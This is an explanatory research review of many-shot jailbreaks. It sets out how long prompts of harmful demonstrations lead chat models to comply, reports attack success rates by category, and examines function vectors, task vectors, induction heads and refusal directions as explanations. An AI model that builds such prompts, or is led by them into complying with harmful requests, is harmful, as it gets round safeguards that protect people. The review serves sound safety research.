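# Function vectors, task vectors and many-shot jailbreaks: do harmful demonstrations build a compliance task inside the model?

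## What is the in-context-learning account of many-shot jailbreaks?

A many-shot jailbreak is a way of getting a chatbot to answer a request that its developers trained it to refuse. The attacker writes one long prompt containing tens to hundreds of demonstrations (also called shots), each a harmful request followed by an assistant's compliant answer, and puts the real request at the end. The model would normally refuse that request if it were sent alone, but after enough demonstrations it often complies, even though its weights (the numbers set during training) haven't changed.

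Researchers disagree about what happens inside the model when a many-shot jailbreak works. According to the in-context-learning account, the model picks up the task "answer the request, even if it is harmful" from the demonstrations, much as it would pick up a translation task from a few translated words, and this task then overrides refusal. A competing explanation is that long prompts weaken safety behaviour whatever they contain.

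### Inside a language model

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and repeating that step produces text. The context window is the amount of text a model can take in at once. At the start of 2023, a typical window held around 4,000 tokens, the length of a long essay. By April 2024, some models accepted a million, according to *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), a post by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Prompts with hundreds of demonstrations became practical only with that growth.

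Most current language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. Each token position has a vector, a long list of numbers, and each layer takes this vector as input and adds its output to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream and describes it as a communication channel. The stream does no processing itself, but whatever one layer adds stays available to later layers unless one of them removes it. Because the contributions add up, a researcher can also add or subtract a vector and see how the answer changes. Much of the evidence about refusal and in-context tasks comes from such interventions.

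Layers contain attention heads, each of which copies a weighted mix of information from earlier tokens to the current one. An important type here is the induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of the token that followed it. If a text has mentioned "Marie Curie" and "Marie" appears again, an induction head makes "Curie" more likely. Elhage and colleagues found such heads in very small transformers, but only in those with at least two attention layers. Two layers are necessary because a head in an earlier layer must first mark each token with the identity of the token before it.

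In-context learning is a language model's ability to learn a task from examples in the prompt, with no change to its weights. A user who lists several English words with their French equivalents, followed by another English word, will usually get the French for it without asking for a translation. Researchers first demonstrated this ability in GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. They were still studying how it works when *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) reviewed the subject.

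Refusal, by contrast, comes from fine-tuning. After a model's initial training on large amounts of text, developers train it further to help with ordinary requests and decline harmful ones. They do this partly by supervised learning, in which the model imitates sample answers, and partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that people or other models rate more highly. This training changes the model's weights before any user types a prompt. An attacker who can only write prompts therefore cannot undo it directly, and in-context learning is one of the few ways left to get around it.

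### The attack on Claude 2.0

The standard description of the attack comes from Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024), in *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, who ran most of their experiments on Claude 2.0, an Anthropic model from 2023. They had a language model write about 10,000 harmful questions, spread evenly over four categories of misuse, and removed the duplicates. They put varying numbers of question-and-answer pairs before a final question. A classifier built on Claude 2.0 sorted the responses into refusals and potentially harmful answers, and it matched human labels on 98% of 2,000 examples.

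Percentage of harmful responses from Claude 2.0, by number of demonstrations:

| Demonstrations | Deception | Discrimination | Illegal or regulated goods | Violence and hate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.17 | 0.78 | 0.00 | 0.39 |
| 32 | 18.36 | 8.20 | 11.72 | 3.91 |
| 128 | 51.17 | 64.45 | 39.84 | 28.91 |
| 205 | 72.66 | 67.58 | 57.42 | 39.06 |

In the deception category, the rate of harmful responses rose from about 1% at 8 demonstrations to 18% at 32, 51% at 128 and 73% at 205. A handful of demonstrations had almost no effect, which is why earlier work with short prompts gave little indication of how effective the attack would become. The effect also varied by category. At 205 demonstrations, Claude 2.0 still gave no harmful response to about six in ten of the violent or hateful requests. Anil and colleagues saw no plateau in prompts of up to nearly 70,000 tokens, so the rates in the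 last row of the table would probably rise further with more demonstrations.

These figures are for an old model, and Anthropic reported in its 2024 post that it had already put some mitigations in place, but the weakness persists. Dai and Patel (2026), in *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?*, tested four openly available models with up to 128 demonstrations. In Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-3.1-32B and Gemma-4-31B, compliance with harmful requests generally rose with the share of harmful demonstrations in the prompt. It stayed low throughout in GPT-OSS-20B, so any explanation of the attack has to allow for a model that largely resists it.

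The Claude 2.0 rates alone cannot establish the mechanism, because the number of demonstrations and the length of the prompt rise together down the table. Anil and colleagues proposed that the attack relies on mechanisms similar to those behind in-context learning. Their main evidence was that the attack's effectiveness and performance on harmless tasks, such as trivia and commonsense questions, both follow power laws as examples are added. Anthropic's post goes a little further and describes the attack as a "special case" of in-context learning. In a loose sense, this is nearly true by definition, since the prompt changed the model's behaviour without changing its weights. A narrower and more interesting claim is that the particular components that handle ordinary in-context tasks also produce the jailbreak.

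Anil and colleagues offered a toy model for that narrower version but no experiment, and left testing such mechanisms to future work. In the toy model, early layers gather information about each demonstration at its last token. A single attention head in a middle layer averages over those last tokens and writes the result at the final question. The remaining layers then produce an answer from only the question and that average. The toy model simplifies earlier findings about how models represent tasks, and those findings came from prompts with around ten examples, not hundreds. It also treats everything after the averaging head as one unspecified function, so it doesn't represent refusal separately.

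Two years later, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* that the specific mechanism "remains unexplained". They then proposed that the demonstrations act like temporary fine-tuning on harmful data.

### Four claims that can fail separately

Joined to what researchers have learned about ordinary in-context tasks, the hypothesis becomes a chain of four claims:

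1. Attention heads, induction heads among them, detect the pattern that repeats across the demonstrations: a harmful request, then a compliant answer.
2. Other heads compress this pattern into a compliance representation, a vector that stands for "answer the request, even if it is harmful".
3. The compliance representation reaches the position where the model's own answer begins.
4. At that position it outweighs refusal.

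The jailbreak needs all four if the account is right, but evidence for one is not evidence for the next.

An induction head in the strict sense matches repeated tokens, and a demonstration about fraud shares few tokens with one about drugs, apart from the layout of the dialogue. Induction heads might therefore respond only to the alternation of user and assistant, in which case something else would have to detect that the assistant keeps complying with requests it should refuse. Alternatively, the heads might detect compliance in general, without distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones. A long run of polite, ordinary help should then work as a jailbreak too.

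The compression claim is based on *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (Todd, Li and colleagues, 2023), which found that a small number of attention heads carry a compact representation of the task the examples demonstrate. The summed average output of those heads is a function vector. When a researcher adds it to the residual stream, the model performs the task on a new input without any examples. A head with a large measured effect of this kind is a function-vector head. A task vector is similar, but it is a whole residual-stream state that a researcher copies from a prompt with examples into a prompt without them. The compliance representation would be a function vector or task vector for complying with harmful requests.

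Such a vector may not exist. A model might draw on each demonstration separately when it begins its answer, without ever building a summary of them. "Comply with harmful requests" is also a much looser task than naming the colour of a banana, the sort of example Anil and colleagues use to illustrate their toy model. Function vectors do not always work even for ordinary tasks. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) reports no success so far in using them to make Google's Gemma 3 models perform a task without examples. The account also assumes that detecting the pattern leads to compressing it into a vector, but *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) presents function vectors as a different mechanism from induction, so the two may work in parallel.

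Even if the vector exists, it has to be in the right place. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* also found that function vectors and task vectors tend to be effective only at a few key tokens, such as the colon just before an answer. In a chat, the comparable place is the short run of formatting tokens between the user's request and the reply. A compliance representation could be strong at those tokens in every demonstration but weak there after the final request, perhaps because that request looks different from the earlier ones. It would then reflect text the model had already processed, without influencing what the model does next.

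The claim that the compliance representation outweighs refusal is the part of the account that could fail in the most ways. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied those same formatting tokens in 13 open chat models. They calculated a refusal direction from the difference between the average residual stream on harmful instructions and on harmless ones. Removing this direction from the residual stream suppressed refusal of harmful requests, and adding it made the models refuse even harmless ones. The compliance representation would therefore have a specific direction to outweigh. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) complicates this picture by finding a distinct direction for each of the 11 categories of refusal it compares.

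A compliance representation might be present at the right position but too weak to prevent refusal. This could explain GPT-OSS-20B's low compliance rates, but so could the absence of any compliance representation. Refusal might also fail without a compliance representation overriding it. Zhao and colleagues, whose method *HARC* (2026) adopts, found that recognising a request as harmful and committing to refuse it correspond to separate directions at separate positions. The first appears at the last token of the request and the second in the formatting tokens after it. If the demonstrations interfere with recognition, the model may never start to refuse, and its harmful answer would look the same as one produced by a compliance representation that outweighed refusal.

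So extracting a working compliance vector from a many-shot prompt supports the compression claim but not yet the in-context-learning account. To support the account, a researcher would also need to show that removing the vector at the start of the answer makes the model refuse again.

### The rival explanation

Passive dilution is the hypothesis that added context weakens the model's safety signals regardless of what the model learns from it. As the prompt grows, the final request makes up less of it, and the signals that would trigger refusal get a smaller share of attention. Under this hypothesis, the harmful demonstrations matter only because they make the prompt longer.

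An experiment that separates the two hypotheses has to hold the prompt's length fixed and vary its content. Under pure dilution, a hundred harmless exchanges should raise compliance with harmful requests as much as a hundred harmful ones of the same length. Under the in-context-learning account, they should raise it much less, because they demonstrate a different task. Dai and Patel ran a similar comparison. They fixed the number of demonstrations, cut each one to at most 2,000 characters, and varied the harmful share from none to all. Compliance rose with the harmful share in three of their four models, which is hard to explain by dilution alone.

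The opposite test uses long prompts without harmful demonstrations. *When Refusals Fail* (2025) describes such a test on AI agents, with up to 200,000 tokens of padding. At the same lengths, refusal rates rose in some models and fell in others, which suggests that length affects refusal but not in a consistent direction.

Behaviour of this kind can show that the demonstrations' content matters, but not that a compact vector carries it, because a model that drew on each demonstration separately would be just as sensitive to content. Testing for a vector requires ablation, in which researchers disable a component, usually by replacing its output with an average, and see what depends on it. If the in-context-learning account is right, disabling the function-vector heads while keeping the prompt the same length should restore refusal, whereas passive dilution gives no reason to expect any change.

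## How do attention heads turn examples into a task representation?

Researchers can test the in-context-learning account by disabling the function-vector heads only if they know which heads those are. They developed methods for finding these heads on tasks far simpler than compliance, such as giving the opposite of a word or translating it into French. Many of the experiments also used small models without safety training. Applying any of the results to jailbreaks therefore requires further argument, and some results apply better than others.

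### An induction head at work

Suppose a model has read "The cat sat on the mat. The cat" and must predict the next word. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, use this sentence to illustrate how two attention heads in different layers complete a repeated pattern:

1. A head in an earlier layer copies information from every token into the position after it. The position of "sat" now holds the information that "cat" came just before.
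2. At the second "cat", the induction head compares the current token with that stored information. It finds a match at "sat" and attends to it, which means that "sat" gets a large weight in the mix the head copies.
3. The head copies "sat" to the current position, and this raises the probability of "sat" as the next word.

Once the model has produced "sat", the same two heads make "on" more likely, so they can reproduce the whole sentence. The mechanism works for any words. Olsson and colleagues define an induction head by its behaviour on repeated sequences of random tokens, where word associations learned in training can't help the model predict the next token.

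Learning a task requires more than repeating a sentence. Olsson and colleagues proposed that when the current token resembles an earlier one, similar heads in large models promote a token resembling the one that came next. They argued that such heads might account for most in-context learning. They followed 34 transformers through training and found that induction heads formed during a short early period, just when in-context learning improved sharply. When they changed the architecture so that the heads formed at a different time, the timing of the improvement changed too. In small models, disabling the heads removed much of the in-context learning. They acknowledge that the evidence for large models was mainly correlational.

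Even literal induction could contribute to a many-shot jailbreak. In every demonstration, the same formatting tokens open the assistant's turn and are followed by the start of a compliant answer. At the start of the final answer, an induction head would make the opening words of the earlier answers more likely. A model that has begun to comply may well continue, and this could all happen without any compliance representation. It therefore matters whether in-context learning depends on induction heads or on heads that carry a summary of the task.

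### Extracting a function vector

Todd and colleagues began with a crude test on GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. They averaged the residual stream at the last token of many antonym prompts, then added that average to the residual stream while the model processed a single word with no examples. Adding it at one middle layer made GPT-J produce the right antonym 24.3% of the time. The residual stream evidently contained information about the task, and the function-vector procedure is meant to find the attention heads that put it there.

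1. **Average.** Collect a set of prompts $P_t$ for a task $t$, each with several input-output pairs and a final input, and keep only those the model answers correctly. For every attention head $a$, average its output at the last token:

$$\bar a^{\,t} = \frac{1}{|P_t|}\sum_{p \in P_t} a(p)$$

2. **Shuffle.** Make a second set of prompts in which the outputs no longer belong to their inputs. A shuffled prompt $\tilde p$ has the usual format and plausible words, but the examples no longer show the rule.

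3. **Patch.** Run the model on a shuffled prompt, replace one head's output with its average from step 1, and measure the change in the probability of the right answer $y$. Here $f(\tilde p)[y]$ is the probability the model gives to $y$:

$$\text{gain}(a, \tilde p) = f(\tilde p \mid a := \bar a^{\,t})[y] - f(\tilde p)[y]$$

4. **Rank.** Average each head's gain over many shuffled prompts and many tasks, and keep the small set $A$ of heads with the highest averages.

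5. **Sum.** Add up the average outputs of those heads for the task in question. The result is the function vector:

$$v_t = \sum_{a \in A} \bar a^{\,t}$$

An example with invented numbers may help. Imagine a model with three heads whose outputs have two components, where a real model would have hundreds of heads and thousands of components. On two ordinary antonym prompts, head A outputs (0.5, −0.1) and (0.7, −0.3), so its average is (0.6, −0.2). The researcher then shuffles a prompt so that it reads "hot → short, tall → cold, early →". The model gives "late" a probability of only 0.10. With head A's average patched in, the probability rises to 0.34, a gain of 0.24. Repeating this for the other heads, and for a second shuffled prompt that ends in "open", gives:

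| Head | Average output | Gain for "early" | Gain for "open" | Mean gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.6, −0.2) | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| B | (0.1, 0.5) | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| C | (−0.4, 0.3) | 0.01 | −0.01 | 0.00 |

Heads A and B are selected, and their average outputs sum to (0.7, 0.3). To test this vector, the researcher gives the model only "rough →", with no examples. If the residual stream at the arrow is (1.0, −0.4), adding the vector changes it to (1.7, −0.1). If the later layers now produce "smooth", the vector has supplied the task information that the examples would have provided.

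Todd and colleagues built function vectors from 10 of 448 heads in GPT-J and 100 of 5,120 in Llama 2 70B, the largest model they tested. They added the vectors about a third of the way through the layers. Across six tasks, this raised accuracy without examples in the prompt from 5.5% to 57.5% in GPT-J and from 8.2% to 83.8% in Llama 2 70B. These figures cover only inputs that the model answers correctly when given ten examples, so they measure how much of its ten-example performance the vector recovers. The vectors also worked in running text. After an opening such as 'The word "x", means', GPT-J gave an antonym 1.5% of the time without the antonym vector and 55.2% with it.

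A function vector seems to start a task rather than contain its answer. Adding it in a late layer has much less effect, which suggests that later layers still have to compute the answer. Within the examples, the selected heads attend mostly to the outputs, which in a many-shot jailbreak would be the assistant's answers.

This procedure doesn't suit compliance well. If a researcher shuffles the answers among harmful demonstrations, the assistant in them answers the wrong questions but still never refuses. The shuffled prompt still demonstrates compliance, so patching in a head's average could show little gain even if that head carried the compliance representation. Pairing the same requests with refusals would make a better contrast. The scoring would also have to change, because there is no single right answer whose probability could rise. A researcher might measure the probability of a typical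 refusal instead, but heads that score well might be involved in refusing and have nothing to do with the demonstrated task.

### Task vectors and their namesake

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, reached a similar result at about the same time with a simpler method. Their prompts put an arrow between input and output, as in "Apple → Red, Lime → Green". They added a dummy input, such as "Plum →", because a state taken from the real question might already contain its answer. They saved the entire residual-stream state at the last arrow in a chosen layer as the task vector. Then they gave the model a new input and an arrow, with no examples, and replaced the state at that arrow with the task vector.

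The experiments covered 18 tasks and seven models with 2.8 to 30 billion parameters. The task vector preserved about 80–90% of the accuracy the models had with examples, whereas without examples or a vector they reached only 10–20%. The best layer for the vector was in the middle of the network. Because a task vector replaces everything at its position, it can also carry information unrelated to the task.

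Hendel and colleagues also gave the model examples of one task while inserting the task vector for another. The model mostly followed the vector, even though the examples were still in the prompt. When the examples turned present-tense verbs into the past tense and the vector was for turning them into "-ing" forms, the model gave the "-ing" form 95% of the time. In two other pairs of tasks, it performed the inserted task 77% and 78% of the time. This experiment comes closest to the conflict a jailbreak would involve. If compliance works the same way, replacing the state at the start of the answer with one from a prompt that demonstrates refusal should stop the jailbreak, even with every harmful demonstration still in place.

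The comparison may not be so direct, because Hendel and colleagues tested only single-token answers, and a harmful answer can run to hundreds of tokens. Intervening once at the start might be enough, since the opening words become part of the context for the rest, but their experiments don't test this. For running text, Todd and colleagues added the function vector at every new token.

"Task vector" has an older meaning in model editing. Ilharco and colleagues coined the term for the difference between a model's weights after fine-tuning on a task and its weights before. Adding this difference to the weights changes the model for every later prompt. The task vectors of Hendel and colleagues are temporary states that the model computes while it processes one prompt. A many-shot jailbreak does not change the weights, so only this second kind can be part of the explanation.

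### Which heads few-shot learning depends on

Olsson and colleagues had argued that induction heads are important for in-context learning, and Todd and colleagues had argued the same for function-vector heads. Kayo Yin and Jacob Steinhardt compared the two kinds of head in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*. They studied 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters: seven from the Pythia family, four versions of GPT-2, and Llama 2 7B.

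Yin and Steinhardt gave every attention head in 12 models two scores. The induction score is the share of a head's attention that goes to the correct earlier token when a random sequence of 50 tokens repeats. The function-vector score is the gain from Todd and colleagues' patching step, averaged over tasks with ten examples per prompt. They then compared the top 2% of heads on each score. The two groups had no heads in common in seven models and overlapped by 5–15% in the other five. Function-vector heads tended to be in slightly deeper layers than induction heads.

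The scores are nevertheless correlated. In most models, the typical function-vector head ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and the typical induction head ranked about as high on the function-vector score. This complicates ablation, because disabling the heads with the highest induction scores also disables some that carry function vectors. Yin and Steinhardt therefore ran a second round of ablations, which they call ablation with exclusion. When disabling induction heads, they spared the top 2% of function-vector heads, and vice versa.

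Yin and Steinhardt measured accuracy on 19 few-shot tasks that they had not used to score the heads. In the first round, disabling induction heads reduced accuracy more than disabling random heads did, as earlier studies had found. The second round excluded heads that were both induction heads and function-vector heads. Disabling the remaining induction heads then did little more harm than disabling random heads in models with over a billion parameters. Disabling the remaining function-vector heads still greatly reduced accuracy. Earlier studies seem to have credited induction heads with an effect that came mostly from heads of both types.

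In the ablations, the gap between the two kinds of head widened with model size. They mattered about equally in the 70-million-parameter model, while few-shot accuracy in the larger models depended mainly on function-vector heads. If this trend continued beyond 7 billion parameters, it would be one reason to expect demonstrations to influence larger models more strongly. However, the function-vector scores show no clear trend with size. They were highest in the Pythia models with 1 and 1.4 billion parameters and low in both the smallest Pythia model and Llama 2 7B. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that the number of dimensions per head may also affect the scores.

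Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. In models with more than 345 million parameters, disabling induction heads reduced this improvement more than disabling function-vector heads did, although the difference shrank as models grew. This measure and few-shot accuracy therefore partly reflect different abilities. A many-shot jailbreak may draw on both, since it demonstrates a task and is also a very long text with a repeating structure. The ablations make copying an unlikely explanation for ordinary few-shot accuracy, but copying could still contribute to a jailbreak.

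Yin and Steinhardt also examined the Pythia models at different points in training. Induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps. Function-vector heads appeared at around step 16,000 and kept getting stronger. Many function-vector heads started with high induction scores, which fell as their function-vector scores rose, but no head changed from a function-vector head into an induction head.

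Some heads appear to switch from induction to the more complex function-vector mechanism during training. One interpretation is that learning induction helps them learn the function-vector mechanism. Another is that they do both jobs and only appear to switch because their attention spreads over more kinds of pattern. Yin and Steinhardt lean towards the first. Disabling function-vector heads with low induction scores hurt accuracy a great deal, which suggests that function-vector heads don't need induction to work. But the first interpretation doesn't explain why some of them never had high induction scores during training.

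The link between induction heads and function-vector heads therefore arises mostly during training. Induction heads may help function-vector heads develop then, without providing their input when the model reads a prompt. The in-context-learning account can still hold, but its first claim should then refer to whatever heads detect the repeated compliance, rather than to induction heads in particular.

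### What more examples add

Many-shot jailbreaks use far more than ten examples, so it matters how a task representation changes as examples accumulate. In *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) broke function vectors down into the contributions of single examples. For each example, they let the last token attend only to that example and the final input, and recorded the resulting function vector. A weighted sum of these vectors came very close to the vector from the full prompt, with an average cosine similarity of at least 0.925 (1 would mean the same direction). When added to an input without examples, the weighted sum recovered most of the full vector's effect.

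These prompts had 3, 5 or 10 examples. The structure was also nearly additive in a preliminary check with 20 examples on two tasks. Anil and colleagues assumed roughly the same structure in their toy model of the attack. It is unknown whether the structure remains nearly additive with 200 examples.

The weights depend on how clearly each example shows the task. When all the examples were equally clear, the heads mostly favoured the latest ones. Wang and colleagues then mixed in ambiguous examples, which fit two rules, such as changing a letter and leaving it unchanged. The heads gave more attention to the examples that fit only one rule, and more still when the model could relate the examples to one another. A harmless question with a helpful answer is ambiguous because it fits both ordinary helpfulness and unconditional compliance. If compliance is an in-context task like the others, harmful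 demonstrations should dominate the representation in a mixed prompt.

More examples could also strengthen a signal that is already present with one example. Wessel (2026), in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, studied prompts in which triples of random words follow a pattern, either ABA or ABB, and the model must complete the last triple. Three groups of heads handle the task in turn: the first represents the words as abstract variables, the second applies the pattern to those variables, and the third retrieves the actual word. In Gemma 2-2B, Google's small open model, mostly the same heads did this with one example as with ten, but their effect grew up to eightfold, while accuracy rose from 17% to 99%.

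Wessel then copied the outputs of 16 heads from a ten-example prompt into a prompt with no examples. Accuracy on the ABA pattern rose from 1% to 56%. A function vector multiplied by 25 raised accuracy to 86%. When Wessel also disabled the retrieval heads, accuracy fell to 13%, so the vector has little effect unless later heads can use it.

Both results may have counterparts in jailbreaks. Chat models already comply with most requests, so harmful demonstrations might only strengthen the input to existing machinery for answering, rather than build that machinery. A compliance signal would then already be present after 8 demonstrations, when Claude 2.0 almost always refused, but would be too weak to prevent refusal. Since readout heads are also needed, another possible reason for GPT-OSS-20B's resistance is that it forms a compliance representation that its later layers don't use. Measuring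 the vector alone wouldn't reveal this. However, the pattern task is extremely simple, and Wessel leaves open whether the amplification extends to richer reasoning.

Longer prompts may also make a task vector harder to find. In *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers from scratch on synthetic problems, such as inferring a linear equation from up to 63 examples. Task vectors emerged, but many were weak or spread over several places in the network. They were clearest just before additional examples stopped improving the predictions, then tended to disperse. In deeper models, the task information seemed to spread across layers. A researcher looking for a single compliance vector in a prompt with 200 demonstrations might therefore find little, even if the model had learned the task.

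In pretrained language models, the task vector seems to stabilize as examples are added. *Assessing the Limits of In-Context Learning beyond Functions using Partially Ordered Relation* (2025) compares task vectors from prompts with 10 to 100 examples of ordering relations. With up to about 30 examples, vectors from prompts of different lengths formed separate clusters. With more, the clusters overlapped, which suggests that further examples hardly changed the representation. The evidence is a two-dimensional plot, which can distort distances.

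Still, it is a problem for the account, because Claude 2.0's compliance kept rising steeply well past 32 demonstrations. If a compliance vector also settled at around 30, something else would have to cause most of that increase. The cause could be small but steady growth in the vector's strength, which a plot of this kind might not show, or an effect of prompt length unrelated to the task.

### Heads that work against the task

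*Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (Wang, 2026) found that some task-sensitive heads work against the task, which the extraction procedure can obscure because it keeps the heads that help most. The experiments used three Pythia models with 410 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Each prompt showed four pairs of digits labelled A or B according to a hidden rule, such as whether the two digits add up to more than 7, and the model had to label a fifth pair.

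Wang selected heads that responded to the labels in the examples, then tested whether each one pushed the model towards the correct answer (a "writer") or away from it (a "canceller"). Across three models and two families of rules, Wang identified 54 writers and 27 cancellers, counting a head once for each family in which it had a role. Disabling the cancellers improved accuracy on new prompts by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points in all six combinations of model and rule family, while disabling the writers lowered it in all six.

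In the smallest model, on one family of rules, the two groups of heads (writers and cancellers) almost exactly offset each other. Removing the writers lowered the log-probability of the correct label relative to the wrong one by 0.25, removing the cancellers raised it by 0.29, and removing both left it practically unchanged. Someone who only removed both groups together might have concluded that these heads had no effect.

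The same mistake is possible with jailbreaks. If disabling all the heads that respond to harmful demonstrations left the model's compliance rate unchanged, this would not rule out the in-context-learning account, because the group might contain both writers that promote compliance and cancellers that promote refusal. Researchers would have to ablate the two kinds separately to find out. A drop in compliance would not confirm the account either, because the disabled heads might play a different role in a jailbreak than in the tasks used to select them. Wang found that one group of heads suppressed correct labels in the digit task but supported correct answers in an antonym task.

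I would be a mistake to rely heavily on the numbers.

The models are small, and before any ablation they chose correctly between two labels only 55–61% of the time. Wang also selected heads by a different method from Todd and colleagues, so the two sets of heads may not match.

### Format, and the difference between showing and telling

Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, asked whether a function vector represents a task in the abstract or only as presented in one kind of prompt. They presented each of seven relations, such as antonyms and cause and effect, as open questions in English, open questions in another language, and multiple choice. In four Llama and Qwen models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, the function vectors for the same relation pointed in almost unrelated (nearly orthogonal) directions for open questions and multiple choice.

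They then looked for heads whose output stayed similar across formats when the relation was the same. They call the sum of these heads' outputs a concept vector. The two sets of heads hardly overlapped, and no model had a head that ranked in the top five of both.

In one of their tests, a prompt mixed examples of antonyms with examples of English-to-French translation and ended with "salty". Without intervention, Llama 3.1 70B favoured the French translation and gave "sweet" a probability of 2%. An antonym function vector taken from open questions in English raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points. One taken from French questions promoted the beginnings of French antonyms, and one taken from multiple-choice questions promoted an opening bracket. Concept vectors from all three formats raised the probability of "sweet", by 35 to 54 points. But they had almost no effect when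 the prompt contained no antonym examples, which suggests that they could strengthen a task that was already present, whereas function vectors could start one.

This limits Todd and colleagues' finding about portability but doesn't contradict it. They tested 20 other templates, which changed the prefixes and separators around the examples, and the vectors still raised GPT-J's accuracy on inputs without examples from 6% to 40%. Turning an open question into multiple choice is a bigger change because it alters what an answer looks like.

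A compliance vector could be just as specific to its format. If a vector extracted from demonstrations in one dialogue layout failed in another, the model might still represent compliance in both. A signal that appears in every format might work like a concept vector, representing that an assistant is complying with harmful requests without causing the model to comply. Such a signal could be useful for monitoring, but it wouldn't explain why the jailbreak works.

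Instructions and demonstrations also seem to involve different heads. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, extracted function vectors from short written instructions, such as "Map a country to its capital city". When inputs had no examples or instructions, these vectors raised the best models' accuracy from below 20% to above 50%. The 20 most important heads for instructions and the 20 most important for demonstrations had 7 in common in Llama 3.2 3B and only 4 in Llama 3.1 8B.

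The training that turns a base model into a chat assistant made function vectors from instructions considerably more effective, but Davidson and colleagues saw little sign that it adapted the heads for demonstrations. Safety training happens at the same stage. If it also leaves those heads alone, a model could learn to refuse a harmful request while demonstrations continued to work through a mechanism that the training barely changed. This is speculative, since all of their roughly 50 tasks were harmless. Still, the results suggest that researchers who look for the compliance representation by instructing a model to ignore its rules shouldn't expect to find the same heads at work in a many-shot prompt. Davidson and colleagues similarly note that a detector designed for one way of presenting a task may miss another.

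### How much one vector can hold

*Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (Dong, Jiang et al., 2025) proposes that a task vector acts like a single demonstration blended from all the demonstrations in the prompt, which would limit the rules the vector can express. In a simplified transformer, the model represents the rule as a matrix $W$ that turns an input $x$ into an output $y = Wx$. With only one blended demonstration, the matrix has rank one, so it has the form $W = uv^\top$ for some vectors $u$ and $v$, and every output is a multiple of $u$.

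Some tasks run in both directions, such as changing lower-case letters to capitals and capitals to lower case. These require both $y = Wx$ and $x = Wy$. Both $x$ and $y$ must then be multiples of $u$, so $y = cx$ for some number $c$. Substituting this into the second equation gives $x = Wy = cWx = cy = c^2x$, so $c$ is 1 or −1. A rank-one matrix can therefore swap two vectors only if they are equal or one is the negative of the other.

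Dong and colleagues found the predicted weakness in the original 7-billion-parameter LLaMA. With ten examples, accuracy in per cent was:

| Task | With examples in the prompt | With a task vector |
|---|---|---|
| Lower case to capitals | 100 | 91 |
| Capitals to lower case | 100 | 99 |
| Both directions | 100 | 55 |
| Present tense to "-ing" form | 99 | 95 |
| "-ing" form to present tense | 100 | 97 |
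| Both directions | 80 | 41 |

In the letter task, the vector led the model to the correct letter but not reliably to the correct case. The exceptions were copying, where the output equals the input, and antonyms, which resemble a change of sign. On some two-way tasks, including translation between English and French, the model also did poorly with the examples in the prompt, so not every failure is due to the vector. Using several vectors helped a little. In the 13-billion-parameter version, with four examples in the prompt, inserting a vector at every arrow raised accuracy on two-way tasks from 70.4% to 72.5%.

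A single vector could probably produce unconditional compliance, because the model can already answer questions and the vector would only have to push it towards answering, in the same direction for every request. If the demonstrations instead taught the model to comply only with requests like those in the prompt, the effect would have to depend on the request, and one vector might not capture it. If a single extracted vector failed to reproduce the jailbreak, that would therefore rule out the simplest form of the compliance representation, but the model might still use several vectors or attend to the demonstrations again as it answers.

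## What do models learn from harmful demonstrations?

A demonstration in which an assistant helps with fraud is consistent with several rules. A model could learn from it to comply with anything, to comply with harmful requests in particular, to copy the format of the answer, or to play a character who doesn't mind causing harm. The compliance representation would differ in each case, and an experiment designed to find one could easily miss another.

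These readings make different predictions about harmless demonstrations, in which the assistant gives a helpful answer to an ordinary question:

- If the model learns to comply with anything, harmless demonstrations should increase compliance with harmful requests as much as harmful ones do.
- If it learns to comply with harmful requests, harmless demonstrations should make no difference, because a chat model already answers ordinary questions.
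- If it copies a format, harmless demonstrations in the same format should again work as well as harmful ones, and the models that copy most faithfully should also comply most.
- If it plays a character, harmless demonstrations should reduce compliance, as long as they suggest a careful assistant. The character should also affect answers to questions that have nothing to do with the demonstrations.

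A model could be playing a character and still be using a task vector, because its compliance representation could be a vector for that character. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) models in-context examples as accumulating evidence for one persona over another. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) treats the persona as the task, and estimates a model's belief in it from how much of that persona's task vector the model's internal state contains.

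### Mixing harmless and harmful demonstrations

Dai and Patel designed their experiments to separate three hypotheses about how demonstrations affect compliance with harmful requests. Under the total-count hypothesis, only the total number of demonstrations matters. Under the harmful-count hypothesis, only the number of harmful demonstrations matters. Under the joint-count hypothesis, both numbers matter, and harmless demonstrations may raise or lower compliance. Dai and Patel call the lowering effect dilution. It is the opposite of passive dilution, which would make a longer prompt less safe whatever it contained.

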